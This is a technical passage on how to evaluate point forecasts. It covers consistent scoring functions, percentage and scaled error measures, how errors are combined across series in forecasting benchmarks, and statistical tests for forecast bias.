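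### Stating the target in advance

Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, uses a simulation to show how badly a comparison can go wrong when nobody states the target. Three forecasters predict the daily value of a volatile asset. The "statistician" knows how the simulation generates the data and forecasts the true mean for each day. The "optimist" always forecasts 5 and the "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. The mean errors in the last column follow from the asset's long-run average value of 1.

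| Forecaster | Mean squared error | MAE | Long-run mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | −4 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | +0.95 |

Across 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist has the lowest MAE of the three, even though it uses none of the data. Almost all of that MAE is bias, since its forecasts are too low by 0.95 on average.

The statistician lost by reporting means, because the median minimizes expected absolute error. In this simulation, each day's median is 0.455 times the mean. Gneiting adds a fourth forecaster who has the same knowledge but reports the median, and this forecaster has clearly the lowest MAE, at 0.86. But those forecasts are less than half the mean, so they are too low by about 0.55 on average. The lowest MAE therefore comes with a large mean bias, even when the forecaster knows the process perfectly.

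People who ask for a forecast usually don't define what they want, so some forecasters report a mean and others a median. Researchers and businesses also tend to use different measures. Gneiting counted 32 papers in the 2008 volume of the *International Journal of Forecasting* that compared forecasts by average scores, of which 21 used squared error and 10 used absolute error. In a 2007 survey of businesses, 9% of respondents used squared error and 36% used absolute error. A company may therefore use a measure that favours the median to test a method that did well in research as a forecast of the mean.

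Gneiting proposes that anyone who requests a single-number forecast should do one of two things. They can announce the scoring function, which is the penalty S(x, y) for forecasting x when the outcome is y. The forecaster can then choose the number with the lowest expected penalty. Or they can name the target, such as the mean, and score the forecasts with a function that is consistent for it. A scoring function is consistent for a target if, whatever the distribution of Y, the target t satisfies

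E S(t, Y) ≤ E S(x, Y) for every forecast x

A penalty function is consistent for a target, such as the mean or median, if no other forecast has a lower expected penalty than the target. It is strictly consistent if every other forecast has a higher expected penalty. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. The maximum absolute error doesn't fit this framework because it isn't an average of penalties for individual forecasts.

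Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, considers it perfectly honest to choose a forecast to suit the announced measure. The forecaster's beliefs about the possible outcomes stay the same, and the measure only determines which summary of those beliefs to report.

Squared error isn't the only function consistent for the mean. Under mild conditions, the others all have the form

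S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

where φ is a convex function, meaning one that curves upwards, and φ′ is its slope. Setting φ(x) = x² gives the squared error. Apart from multiples of it, no other function of this form depends only on the size and sign of the error.

Consistency for the mean ensures that the true mean has the best expected score, but it doesn't determine the order of two flawed forecasts. Like squared error, QLIKE is consistent for the mean when outcomes are positive. It equals y/x − ln(y/x) − 1 and penalises forecasts far below the outcome very heavily. In the simulation, the pessimist easily beats the optimist by squared error, but its average penalty by QLIKE is about 15 points higher than the optimist's. Even when the mean is the target, the choice of measure can therefore change the ranking if every model is imperfect.

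Some targets have no consistent scoring function. Gneiting proves this for conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure in finance that averages the worst outcomes of a distribution, for example the worst 5%. An average penalty can't rank forecasts of this average alone the way it can rank forecasts of a mean or median.

### Scoring one forecast on several measures

Many studies report the MAE, the RMSE and other measures for the same forecasts. Kolassa objects to this in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), a commentary on the M4 competition. If the measures have different targets, one number can't be the best forecast for all of them. As Hewamalage and colleagues summarise his argument, forecasters should supply a separate forecast for each measure. He also argues, by their account, that it makes no sense to fit a model by squared error and then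 test it with the MAE.

In the spare-part example, even a forecaster who knew the distribution perfectly would have to choose between the lowest MAE and the lowest RMSE. A forecast of 1 would have a higher MAE than a forecast of 0 and a higher RMSE than a forecast of 2. Not having the lowest error on every measure is therefore no sign of a poor forecast.

Hewamalage and colleagues accept the argument only if users don't need the same forecasts to do reasonably well on all the measures, but users often do need this. A company may use one sales forecast for ordering, staffing and budgeting, and an error can have different costs in each. *Forecasting and loss functions* argues that this variety of uses makes it impractical to fit a model with the same measure used to evaluate it.

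Several measures can also help diagnose a forecast, even if together they can't determine which forecast is best. In the spare-part example, the forecast of 0 has the lowest MAE, but its RMSE is 14% higher than the mean forecast's and its mean error is +2. Together these suggest a forecast near the median of skewed demand, which the MAE alone would not reveal. *Error measures* similarly recommends looking at several measures while remembering that they favour different forecasts. Gneiting also accepts using several, provided they are all consistent for the same target. That condition makes sense for choosing the best forecast but is too strict for diagnosis, where disagreement between measures is useful.

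There is also evidence that fitting a model by one measure and evaluating it by another often does little harm to accuracy. In a large empirical study, *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2021), Koutsandreas and colleagues ranked forecasting methods by many measures and found only small discrepancies between the results. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, the study also found that using different measures for fitting and evaluation had an insignificant effect on a model's final accuracy. They also cite a 2006 study by Bermúdez and colleagues, which fitted an exponential smoothing model, a method that gives recent observations more weight, by combining three measures. This gave better forecasts overall than fitting by a single measure, even when only one of the three determined the final score.

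These findings are consistent with the simulation with the pessimist, because how much MAE rises when a model forecasts the mean instead of the median depends on how skewed the outcomes are. In the example of two products with a mean of 2 and a median of 1.678, forecasting the mean raises a product's expected MAE by only 3%. It raises the MAE by 13% in the asset simulation and by 30% in the spare-part example. If the difference between competing models is larger than this increase, forecasting the mean is unlikely to change their ranking. In the Quebec emergency-call study, for instance, TimeGPT's MAE was about 32% higher than SARIMAX's.

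But a small change in accuracy can come with a considerable bias. For each of the two products, forecasting the median instead of the mean lowers the expected MAE by 3% but makes the forecast too low by an average of 0.322, or 16% of mean demand. So even when a study finds little difference in MAE between two forecasts, the choice of target may still matter to someone who uses them to order stock.

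### When errors in one direction cost more

Both the mean and the median can be the wrong target if errors in one direction are more expensive. Suppose each unit of shortage costs a and each unit of surplus costs b. Raising the forecast, and the stock with it, by one small unit saves a if demand turns out higher and costs b if it doesn't. At the best forecast the expected saving equals the expected cost:

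a × P(Y > x) = b × P(Y ≤ x)

Rearranging gives P(Y ≤ x) = a/(a + b). If a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus, the best forecast is the 75% quantile, the level that demand stays at or below three-quarters of the time. If the costs are equal, the formula gives the median, so the MAE is the special case in which overestimates and underestimates of the same size count equally.

In the spare-part example, the 75% quantile is 2. With costs of 3 and 1, this forecast costs 5.2 per period, compared with 6.0 for a forecast of 0 and 6.4 for a forecast of 6. It equals the mean only by coincidence, because the higher cost of shortages happens to raise the best forecast above the median by the same amount that the mean exceeds the median. The best forecast under unequal costs generally has a nonzero mean error.

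A forecast of emergency calls may need to be biased upward if predicting too few calls costs more than predicting too many. Suppose the mean forecast for a day is 273 calls, the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 24, and each call the forecast is too low costs three times as much as each call it is too high. The 75% quantile is 0.67 standard deviations above the mean, or about 289 calls. Planning for 289 calls instead of 273 would cut the expected cost by 20%, but it would also raise the MAE from about 19 to 23 calls and produce a mean error of −16. An analyst who chose by MAE, or by how close the mean error was to zero, would choose 273, the forecast with the higher expected cost.

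A fair comparison under these costs would penalize each forecast by 3 for every call it is too low and by 1 for every call it is too high, then average the penalties. This scoring function is consistent for the 75% quantile. Requesting that quantile by name also helps prevent readers from mistaking 289 for the number of calls to expect on average.

The economist Clive Granger studied this problem in his 1969 paper *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*. Statistical theory usually assumed that costs grew with the square of the error, but Granger argued that this was unlikely in economics and management, where costs often differ between forecasts that are too high and too low. He suggested adding a constant to the usual forecast, which he considered a useful though imperfect correction. He also proved that, under fairly general conditions, the constant can be zero if the costs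 are symmetric.

Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, point out that Granger's result for normal data assumes the uncertainty is the same at all times. Financial markets, for example, have calm and turbulent periods. If the outcome is normal with mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ at time t, the best forecast is

μₜ + σₜ × Φ⁻¹(a/(a + b))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations. With costs of 3 and 1, the forecaster should always add 0.67 standard deviations, which means adding more when the outcome is harder to predict. The right adjustment also depends on the shape of the cost function. For one that rises roughly exponentially on one side and linearly on the other, the addition grows with the variance, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples it.

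A constant addition can therefore do harm in calm periods. Suppose the costs are 3 and 1, and a forecaster always adds the amount that suits the usual level of uncertainty. If the standard deviation falls below about 46% of its usual level, adding that amount costs more than adding nothing.

When forecasting too high and forecasting too low have unequal costs, a good forecast can have a bias that changes over time. A faulty model with a conditional bias can show the same pattern. A mean error of −16 calls could come from a model that overestimates demand or from a forecaster who deliberately forecasts high because shortages are expensive. To tell them apart, an analyst needs to know the forecast's target or the costs, or use a test that allows for unequal costs.

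## Combining errors across series of different size

Most companies forecast many series at once. A shop with thousands of products wants one accuracy figure per model. Averaging the absolute errors of all the products gives a meaningless figure if the series have different units, such as litres and boxes. If they share a unit but differ in size, the largest series mostly determine the average.

Suppose a shop tests two models, D and E, on milk and candles over the same days. The benchmark is persistence, often called the naive forecast, which repeats the latest observed value.

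| Product | Average daily sales | MAE, naive forecast | MAE, Model D | MAE, Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (bottles) | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| Candles | 10 | 5 | 8 | 4 |

Averaged over both products, the MAE is 29 for D and 32 for E, so D looks better even though its errors on candles are twice as large as E's. If the shop counts milk in crates of 100 bottles, the averages become 4.25 for D and 2.3 for E, so E looks better. Milk has even more influence on the maximum absolute error, which will almost certainly come from milk however badly a model forecasts candles.

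Something similar happened in the M-competition, an early contest between forecasting methods on 1,001 series. Arnold Zellner argued that a Bayesian method was the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) reports that Chris Chatfield re-examined the data and found that five series dominated the RMSE rankings, while the other 996 hardly affected them.

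Forecasters usually divide the errors by some measure of each series' size before averaging them. The choice of divisor and type of average can favour certain forecasts.

### Percentage errors

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the actual value yₜ of the same period:

MAPE = (100/n) × (|e₁|/|y₁| + … + |eₙ|/|yₙ|)

An error of 50 on sales of 1,000 is 5%, and so is an error of 0.5 on sales of 10. Percentage errors have no units, but a single period with zero sales makes their average infinite or undefined, and a period with very low sales can dominate it.

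For positive quantities, the percentage error of a forecast that is too low can't exceed 100%, because the lowest sensible forecast is zero, but the error of one that is too high has no limit. If sales are 100, a forecast of 0 is wrong by 100% and a forecast of 300 by 200%.

MAPE also favours low forecasts when the errors are moderate. Forecasts of 90 and 110 have the same percentage error if the actual value is 100, but the forecaster has to choose a number before knowing the actual value. For a given forecast, missing by the same amount gives a larger percentage error when the forecast is too high, because the error is divided by a smaller actual value. With a forecast of 100, an actual value of 50 gives an error of 100%, while an actual value of 150 gives an error of 33%.

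Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, repeat an example by Kolassa and Schütz in which demand is equally likely to take any value between 10 and 50. The mean and median are both 30, but a forecast of 22 has a lower MAPE. Raising a forecast by a tiny amount δ adds δ/y to the percentage error for each outcome y below it and subtracts δ/y for each outcome above it. MAPE is therefore lowest where the totals of 1/y on either side are equal, which here is at √(10 × 50), or about 22.4. A forecast of 22 has an expected MAPE of 38%, compared with 44% for a forecast of 30. However, it is too low by 8 on average, and its expected MAE is 11.6, compared with 10 for a forecast of 30.

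This bias matters in practice. Davydenko and Fildes studied 6,882 monthly forecasts for 412 household and personal care products. Software produced each forecast, and the manufacturer's experts changed 69% of them. Where the experts raised the forecast, their changes reduced the products' MAE by 4% on average but increased MAPE from 38.9% to 61.5%. Raising a forecast tended to help when demand turned out high and to hurt when it turned out low, so MAPE divided the gains by large numbers and the losses by small ones. A company that relied on MAPE might have concluded that its experts were doing considerable damage and told them to stop raising forecasts.

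Even specialists mix up the direction of this effect. In Hyndsight's *Errors on percentage errors*, the statistician Rob Hyndman admits that he and Anne Koehler reversed it in a 2006 paper. They defined the error as the actual value minus the forecast, but wrote that MAPE penalises positive errors more heavily. Davydenko and Fildes use the same sign convention and make the same mistake.

### The symmetric version

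The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) divides each error by the average of the actual value and the forecast. For positive numbers, each period contributes

200 × |y − x| / (y + x)

where x is the forecast. The contribution can't exceed 200%.

| Actual | Forecast | Percentage error | Symmetric percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 100 | 150 | 50% | 40% |
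| 150 | 100 | 33.3% | 40% |

The measure is symmetric only in that swapping the forecast and the actual value leaves it unchanged, as the last two rows show. If the actual value stays at 100, the measure is much larger for a forecast that is 50 too low than for one that is 50 too high. Goodwin and Lawton (1999) pointed out in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error* that the supposed correction treats positive and negative errors very differently.

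The size of this bias depends on the data. When demand is spread evenly between 10 and 50, the forecast with the lowest expected sMAPE is about 30.5, close to the median of 30. When the data contain many zeros, the bias can be severe and downward. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, notes that a zero outcome contributes the maximum error whatever the forecast, and that sMAPE rewards a forecast of zero when sales are rare enough. He concludes that sMAPE is "either unnecessary or dangerous".

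sMAPE can give strange results for the earlier spare-part example, where demand was 0 in six periods and 1, 2, 5 and 12 in the others. When the forecast and the outcome are both zero, the formula divides zero by zero, so the analyst has to choose a value. If that value is 0, a constant forecast of 0 has an sMAPE of 80%, a forecast of 2 (the mean) has 150%, and a forecast of 0.01 has 199%.

Published sMAPE values may come from different formulas. Hyndman traces several definitions that differ when forecasts or outcomes are negative. In the M3-competition, a successor to the M-competition, the data were all positive but some forecasts were not, and he couldn't reproduce the published sMAPE results with any of the definitions.

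### Dividing by total volume

Another measure divides the total absolute error by the total of the actual values. It is often called the weighted absolute percentage error:

WAPE = Σ|e| / Σ|y|

WAPE can still be calculated when some actual values are zero, as long as their total is above zero. In the shop example, WAPE is 58/1,010, or 5.7%, for Model D and 64/1,010, or 6.3%, for Model E. The divisor is the same for both models, so WAPE always ranks them in the same order as the pooled MAE. WAPE is easier to read, but the result still depends mostly on milk.

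The shop could instead calculate WAPE for each product and average the results. Model D has 5% for milk and 80% for candles, an average of 42.5%. Model E has 6% and 40%, an average of 23%, which is now much lower than D's. Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) ask for both kinds of summary in *Phorecaster 365*, a design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, because the average over series describes a typical series and the pooled figure describes total volume. The pooled figure suits a shop that loses as much from an error of one bottle as from an error of one candle.

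For each product, WAPE targets the median, as MAE does. Some versions divide by the average of past sales instead of the test-period total. R-bloggers warns that this works badly for a series with a trend, because the average changes as new data arrive. An MAE of 20 counts as 20% when past sales average 100, but as only 10% once growth has raised that average to 200.

### Errors relative to a benchmark

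Armstrong and Collopy divided each error by the error of the naive forecast for the same outcome. If a model forecasts 120, the naive forecast is 105 and the outcome is 115, the relative absolute error is 5/10, or 0.5. This adjusts for how hard a series is to forecast as well as for its size, because the naive forecast also has large errors when a series changes a lot.

They tested six measures on 90 annual and 101 quarterly economic and demographic series from the M-competition. They used each measure to rank 11 forecasting methods on the annual series and 13 on the quarterly ones, separately in five subsamples of about 20 series. A reliable measure should give similar rankings in each subsample. The table shows the average correlation between the rankings, and the number of series needed with each measure for equally strong evidence about annual forecasts one year ahead.

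| Measure | Average correlation | Series needed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts better than naive | 0.70 | 18 |
| Median relative absolute error | 0.58 | 19 |
| Geometric mean relative absolute error | 0.53 | 18 |
| MAPE | 0.50 | 49 |
| Median absolute percentage error | 0.40 | 55 |
| RMSE | 0.20 | 170 |

A geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n numbers. Armstrong and Collopy recommended the geometric mean relative absolute error for adjusting a model's settings, because it responds to small changes. For choosing between methods, they recommended the median relative absolute error with few series and the median absolute percentage error with many. They advised against using RMSE across series.

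A measure can rank forecasting methods consistently but incorrectly, for example by always favouring low forecasts. Armstrong and Collopy therefore checked whether the measures agreed with one another. The average correlation between the measures' rankings was 0.34 with 18 annual series and 0.68 with all 90, so part of the disagreement in the smaller sample was noise. The share of forecasts that beat the naive forecast was the most reliable measure, but it ignores the size of the errors. Armstrong and Collopy also acknowledged that they had ignored large errors, which are sometimes the main concern, as with floods or power shortages. The medians they recommended are therefore a poor guide to worst cases.

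Relative errors also have a problem with zeros, because the ratio is infinite when the naive forecast is exactly right. Armstrong and Collopy replaced ratios below 0.01 or above 10 with those limits, which affected about 2% of the annual ratios and 4% of the quarterly ones. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* shows that both kinds of measure can give forecasters an incentive to report numbers that are too low or too high.

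### Scaled errors

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, argued that the measures in use, including those Armstrong and Collopy recommended, failed on ordinary data. They calculated these measures for a series from the M3-competition, monthly stock returns for Disney, and monthly sales of a lubricant. The returns and the lubricant sales included zeros, so percentage errors could be infinite. The M3 series had consecutive equal values, so the naive forecast's error was sometimes zero, and relative errors are calculated by dividing by that error.

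Their alternative was the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). It divides a model's MAE on the test set by the average size of the one-step changes in the training data, which is also the MAE of the naive forecast there:

MASE = MAE / a, where a = (|y₂ − y₁| + … + |y_T − y_{T−1}|) / (T − 1)

Suppose candle sales in the training data were 10, 5, 10, 15 and 10. Each absolute change is 5, so their average, a, is 5. Dividing Model E's MAE of 4 by a gives a MASE of 0.8. The divisor a is zero only if every value in the training data is the same. Of the measures Hyndman and Koehler compared, only MASE worked for all three series, and they proposed it as the standard.

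MASE divides a model's average error by the naive forecast's average error one step ahead, so a model forecasting further ahead can have a MASE above 1 and still be more accurate than the naive forecast. In a random walk, where each change is independent of the last, the naive forecast's typical error nine steps ahead is three times its error one step ahead. A model with a MASE of 2 at that horizon would have errors a third smaller, on average, than the naive forecast's.

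The divisor can also be very small without being zero. If a product sold one unit in the middle of last year and none in the other months, the 11 absolute monthly changes average 0.18. An error of one unit then has a MASE of 5.5, enough to outweigh several ordinary products.

The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), the squared counterpart of MASE, is the square root of the mean squared error divided by the mean squared change in the training data. For candles the mean squared change is 25. If all of Model E's errors have size 4, its RMSSE is √(16/25), or 0.8. Within each series, squaring still gives extra weight to large errors after scaling, and the forecast that minimizes the expected score is still the median for MASE and the mean for RMSSE.

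### Arithmetic or geometric averages

MASE is usually averaged over series with the arithmetic mean. Davydenko and Fildes object that this overrates the benchmark. Suppose a model's MAE is half the naive forecast's on one series and twice the naive forecast's on another. The ratios 0.5 and 2 average 1.25, so the naive forecast looks better. They add in *Forecast Error Measures* (2016) that the ranking can reverse if the other method is used as the benchmark. In this example, the ratios would again be 2 and 0.5, so whichever method is the benchmark looks better.

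They propose dividing each series' MAE by the benchmark's MAE on the same test outcomes and taking a geometric mean weighted by the number of forecasts:

AvgRelMAE = exp[(n₁ ln r₁ + … + n_m ln r_m) / (n₁ + … + n_m)]

Here rᵢ is the ratio for series i and nᵢ is its number of forecasts. Ratios of 0.5 and 2 now average 1, and changing the benchmark doesn't change the ranking of the models. In the shop example, Model D's ratios to the naive forecast are 0.5 for milk and 1.6 for candles. Their arithmetic mean is 1.05, or 5% worse than the naive forecast, but their geometric mean is 0.89, or 11% better. Model E's arithmetic mean is 0.70 and its geometric mean is 0.69.

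Whether the arithmetic mean of MAE ratios is biased depends on how errors translate into losses for the user. Suppose the naive forecast has an MAE of 100 on each of two equally important products, and a model has an MAE of 50 on one and 200 on the other. The model's total error is 250, against 200 for the naive forecast, and the arithmetic mean of the ratios, 1.25, matches this 25% increase. The geometric mean is 1 because halving and doubling cancel out, which makes sense for judging which method is typically better, but not for adding up losses.

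One very good result can also dominate the geometric mean. Suppose a model's ratio is 0.01 on one series, perhaps because the series is almost constant, and 1.5 on nine others. The geometric mean is 0.91, so the model appears 9% better than the benchmark although its errors are 50% larger on nine of the ten series. Davydenko and Fildes recommend leaving out the most extreme 5% of values at each end if there are signs of such outliers.

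Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, defends MASE on different grounds. The Diebold–Mariano test checks whether the average difference in loss between two sets of forecasts could be due to chance. Its usual form requires losses with a finite mean and variance. Dividing all the errors of a series by one constant, as MASE does, keeps the mean and variance finite. Dividing each error by its own actual value or naive error may not, since those divisors can come arbitrarily close to zero.

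Franses simulated 10,000 series and compared two models on 1,000 forecasts in each. With squared, absolute and scaled errors, the test statistic followed the normal distribution, as it should. With percentage, symmetric percentage and relative errors, its distribution was far from normal. But the simulated outcomes were centred on zero, which is the worst case for percentage errors. The problem would be much smaller for the Quebec emergency calls, which average 273 a day.

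His argument doesn't answer Davydenko and Fildes's objection, which is about averaging ratios across many series. Within one series, the scaling constant cancels out of the test, so MASE gives the same result as MAE. An analyst can consistently use scaled errors for testing within a series and a geometric mean for summarising across series.

### Biases that cancel between series

Adding up the series before calculating errors can hide bias, even if the analyst keeps the signs of the errors. Suppose a company's forecasts are too low by 30 units a day in the north and too high by 20 in the south and 10 in the west. The mean error of the total is zero, and the MAE of the total may also be small, but the company still has too few goods in the north and too many in the south and west. Kazemzadeh and Naderi therefore want bias reported separately for each series and each horizon.

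Scaling the errors doesn't prevent this cancellation, and it can change the direction of the combined bias. If a model's forecasts are on average too low by 20 bottles of milk and too high by 4 candles, the mean errors add up to +16 units, which suggests that the model forecasts too low. As shares of average sales, the mean errors are +2% and −40%, and their average of −19% suggests that it forecasts too high.

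Averaging the absolute values of the mean errors prevents positive and negative values from cancelling, but the result is above zero even for unbiased models. If each series has 25 independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10, chance alone produces an average of about 1.6. A list of each series' mean error, with its sign and number of forecasts, is more useful.

The total can also reveal a bias that is too small to detect in single series. Suppose 1,000 products are each under-forecast by an average of 0.5 units a month, which leaves the company 500 units short each month, and the errors for each product have a standard deviation of 10. After 12 months, the typical t statistic is only 0.17 for one product, but about 5.5 for the total if the errors are independent across products and months. To find both kinds of bias, an analyst has to check the individual series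 and their total.

### The worst error, series and horizon

With many series, "worst case" can mean several things. The table gives invented absolute errors, each divided by the scale of its series, as in MASE.

| Series | 1 month ahead | 2 months ahead | 3 months ahead | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| South | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| West | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
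| Average | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.07 |

The worst single error is 2.4, in the forecast for the north two months ahead, and a company might respond by checking the data for that month. The south is the worst series, so the company might look for a better model for it. The worst horizon is three months, so the company might avoid committing to orders that far ahead.

Scaling affects which error is largest. The largest raw error usually comes from a large series, and the largest percentage error from a period with very low sales. In a big collection, the series with the largest average error is often a short one, because an average of a few errors varies more by chance. Studies that report a maximum across series should therefore state what they scaled and averaged before taking it, and how many series they searched.

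### How current benchmarks combine scores

The same choices arise on a larger scale in benchmarks for large pretrained forecasting models. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) combines 100 forecasting tasks from areas such as energy, retail and health. For single-number forecasts, it uses MASE with a seasonal benchmark, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous season, such as the same month last year. It takes the arithmetic mean of MASE over the series and test windows within each task, then combines the tasks in two ways.

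The win rate is the share of comparisons with other models on the same task in which a model has the lower error. It ignores the size of the differences and can change when someone adds a model. The skill score is 1 minus the geometric mean, across tasks, of the ratio of the model's error to the seasonal benchmark's error, with each ratio limited to between 0.01 and 100. Ratios of 0.5, 0.8 and 2 on three tasks have a geometric mean of 0.93, so the skill score is 7%. Their arithmetic mean is 1.1, which would make the model look worse than the benchmark.

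If a model crashes or runs out of time, Shchur and colleagues give it the benchmark's score for that task. This keeps the tasks the same for every model, but a model that would have done worse than the benchmark gets a better score by failing. They also resample the tasks 1,000 times to check how much a comparison between two models depends on the choice of tasks. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) has adopted the same two summaries, with the plain naive forecast as its benchmark.

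Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) introduced GIFT-Eval, which covers 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon. They scored single-number forecasts with a form of MAPE and whole forecast distributions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), then divided both scores by the seasonal benchmark's. The two measures could disagree widely. On web and cloud computing data, Google's TimesFM had a MAPE 2.37 times the benchmark's, but its CRPS was 2% lower.

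*t₀* (2026), a paper on a newer forecasting model, reports that MASE has replaced MAPE in the current scoring and that the overall scores are geometric means over the 97 combinations. MASE and CRPS still weight the series within a dataset differently. MASE scales each series separately, so small series count as much as large ones. The CRPS calculation adds up the losses of all the series and divides by their total volume, as WAPE does, so large series count more. GIFT-Eval also uses some datasets at several horizons, which gives them more weight in the overall score. Shchur and colleagues avoided this in their own benchmark because such tasks are correlated and add little information.

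Neither benchmark's MASE shows whether forecasts are too high or too low. GIFT-Eval calculates it from each model's median forecast, which is usually too low on average for skewed retail data.

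## Testing whether the errors are systematically biased

Statistical tests help separate bias from chance. Each starts from a null hypothesis, such as "the expected error is zero", and gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, analysts reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%. All the tests below need signed errors.

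### Testing the mean error

The usual starting point is the t test. Its null hypothesis is that the expected error is zero, and its statistic is

t = ē / (s/√n)

where ē is the mean error and s is the standard deviation of the n errors. With ten errors, a t beyond ±2.26 has a p-value below 5%. Model A has a mean error of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.82, so t is about 15.5, which chance would almost never produce. Models B and C both have a mean error of zero, so t = 0.

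A t statistic of zero doesn't show that a model is unbiased. Model B's mean error has a standard error of 1.43, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −3.2 to +3.2. The ten errors are therefore consistent with a bias as large as B's MAE of 3. In Model C, opposite biases cancel over each cycle, so the test wouldn't detect them no matter how many cycles the data contained.

If a study reports the mean error, the RMSE and the number of forecasts, readers can calculate t themselves:

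t = ME × √(n − 1) / √(RMSE² − ME²)

For Model A this is 4 × 3/√0.6, or 15.5 again.

The t test assumes that the errors are independent, which is usually false for forecasts more than one step ahead. A forecast made at the end of January for April cannot include shocks from February, March or April, and one made at the end of February for May cannot include shocks from March, April or May. Both errors include the March and April shocks, so they tend to have the same sign. In general, the error of a forecast h steps ahead can share shocks with each of the h − 1 errors before it.

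When the naive forecast predicts a random walk three steps ahead, errors one period apart have a correlation of 2/3 and errors two periods apart 1/3. In a long test, this makes the variance of the mean error about three times what the simple formula gives, so a t-statistic of 3 from that formula should be about 1.7, which is not significant.

The standard remedy is the Newey–West standard error, which replaces s² with

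V = γ₀ + 2 × Σ (1 − k/(L + 1)) × γₖ, summed over k = 1 to L

Here γ₀ is the variance of the errors, γₖ is the covariance between errors k periods apart, and L is the number of lags the analyst includes. The corrected statistic is t = ē/√(V/n).

The weights in this formula shrink the covariances, so including only the h − 1 lags that overlap makes V too small. In the three-step example, V should be 3 times γ₀, but with two lags it is only 2.1 times γ₀. With 12 lags, the number that *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) uses for monthly inflation forecasts, it is 2.8 times γ₀.

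More lags also mean more covariances to estimate, and in a short record these estimates are so noisy that the test rejects too often. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) has this problem with inflation forecasts, whose errors are autocorrelated at longer horizons, so its Diebold–Mariano tests use critical values that allow for the noise in the estimated variance. The same kind of adjustment works for a test of the mean error.

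### Tests for the median

The sign test checks for median bias by counting how many of the n forecasts were too high. Under the null hypothesis of no median bias, that number follows the same distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin.

Model B's forecasts were too high in seven of ten periods. Ten flips of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 34% of the time, so the evidence of median bias is weak. All ten of Model A's forecasts were too low (p = 0.002). Model C's errors were evenly split between too high and too low.

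The sign test ignores the size of the errors, so it needs more data than a t test to detect a constant offset when the errors are normally distributed. With five errors it cannot reach the 5% level, because even five errors of the same sign have a p-value of 6%.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses some of the missing information. It ranks the errors by absolute size, from 1 for the smallest to n for the largest, and adds up the ranks of the positive errors. If the errors are symmetric around zero, this sum should be close to n(n + 1)/4, or 27.5 for ten errors. For Model B the sum is 16.5 and the p-value is about 0.31. The test uses only the order of the sizes, so the error of 12 would still have rank 10 if it were 120.

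The Wilcoxon test's null hypothesis is that the errors are symmetric and have a median of zero. If demand is skewed, a forecaster who always reports the true median still has asymmetric errors, so with enough data the test will reject these forecasts. The sign test is safer for skewed data. Both tests also assume independent errors, so overlapping forecasts make their p-values too small.

Forecasts that are exactly right cause another problem. The sign test usually drops them, while *Assessing point forecast bias across multiple time series* (Davydenko and Goodwin, 2021) counts half of them as too high and interprets any share of too-high forecasts other than 50% as median bias. The spare part has demand of 0 in six periods and 1, 2, 5 and 12 in the others, so its median demand is 0. A constant forecast of 0 is never too high and is exactly right 60% of the time, so the paper's measure is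 30%, which wrongly indicates median bias. When exact hits are common, it's better to check that forecasts are too high at most half the time and too low at most half the time. The forecast of 0 passes this check because the shares are 0% and 40%.

### Bias that changes over time

Model C passes the t test, the sign test and the Wilcoxon test because none of them uses the order of the errors. The runs test checks that order. A run is an unbroken sequence of errors with the same sign, and the null hypothesis is that the signs are in random order.

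Model C has five positive errors followed by five negative ones, which makes two runs. Five positive and five negative errors can be arranged in 252 ways, and only two of these have two runs, so the probability of getting two runs in a random order is about 0.008. Too many runs are also suspicious. A flat forecast of 11 for demand that alternates between 10 and 12 gives ten runs in ten periods, which is just as improbable.

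Model B has six runs, close to the 5.2 expected with three positive and seven negative errors. The runs test is useless for Model A, because its errors all have the same sign and so can form only one run. The test also can't distinguish a changing bias from the shared shocks in overlapping forecasts, which produce long runs even in good models. Analysts should therefore use it on one-step forecasts or on forecasts far enough apart not to overlap.

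A running total of the errors shows when a bias changed. Model C's total climbs to 20 by period 5, then falls back to zero, so its bias changed direction after period 5. On a plot of the total, the slope over any stretch is the mean error for that stretch.

Companies that monitor forecasts as they come in often divide this total by the MAE so far. The result is the tracking signal:

TS = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / MAE

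*Error measures* gives the rule of thumb that a signal consistently outside ±4 is evidence of bias. After five periods, Model C's errors add up to 20 and its MAE is 4, so the signal is 5. A company watching the signal would have had a warning just before the bias reversed. By period 10 the signal is back to zero, so a company that calculated it only at the end of the test would miss the problem. Model B's signal never goes beyond 2.6.

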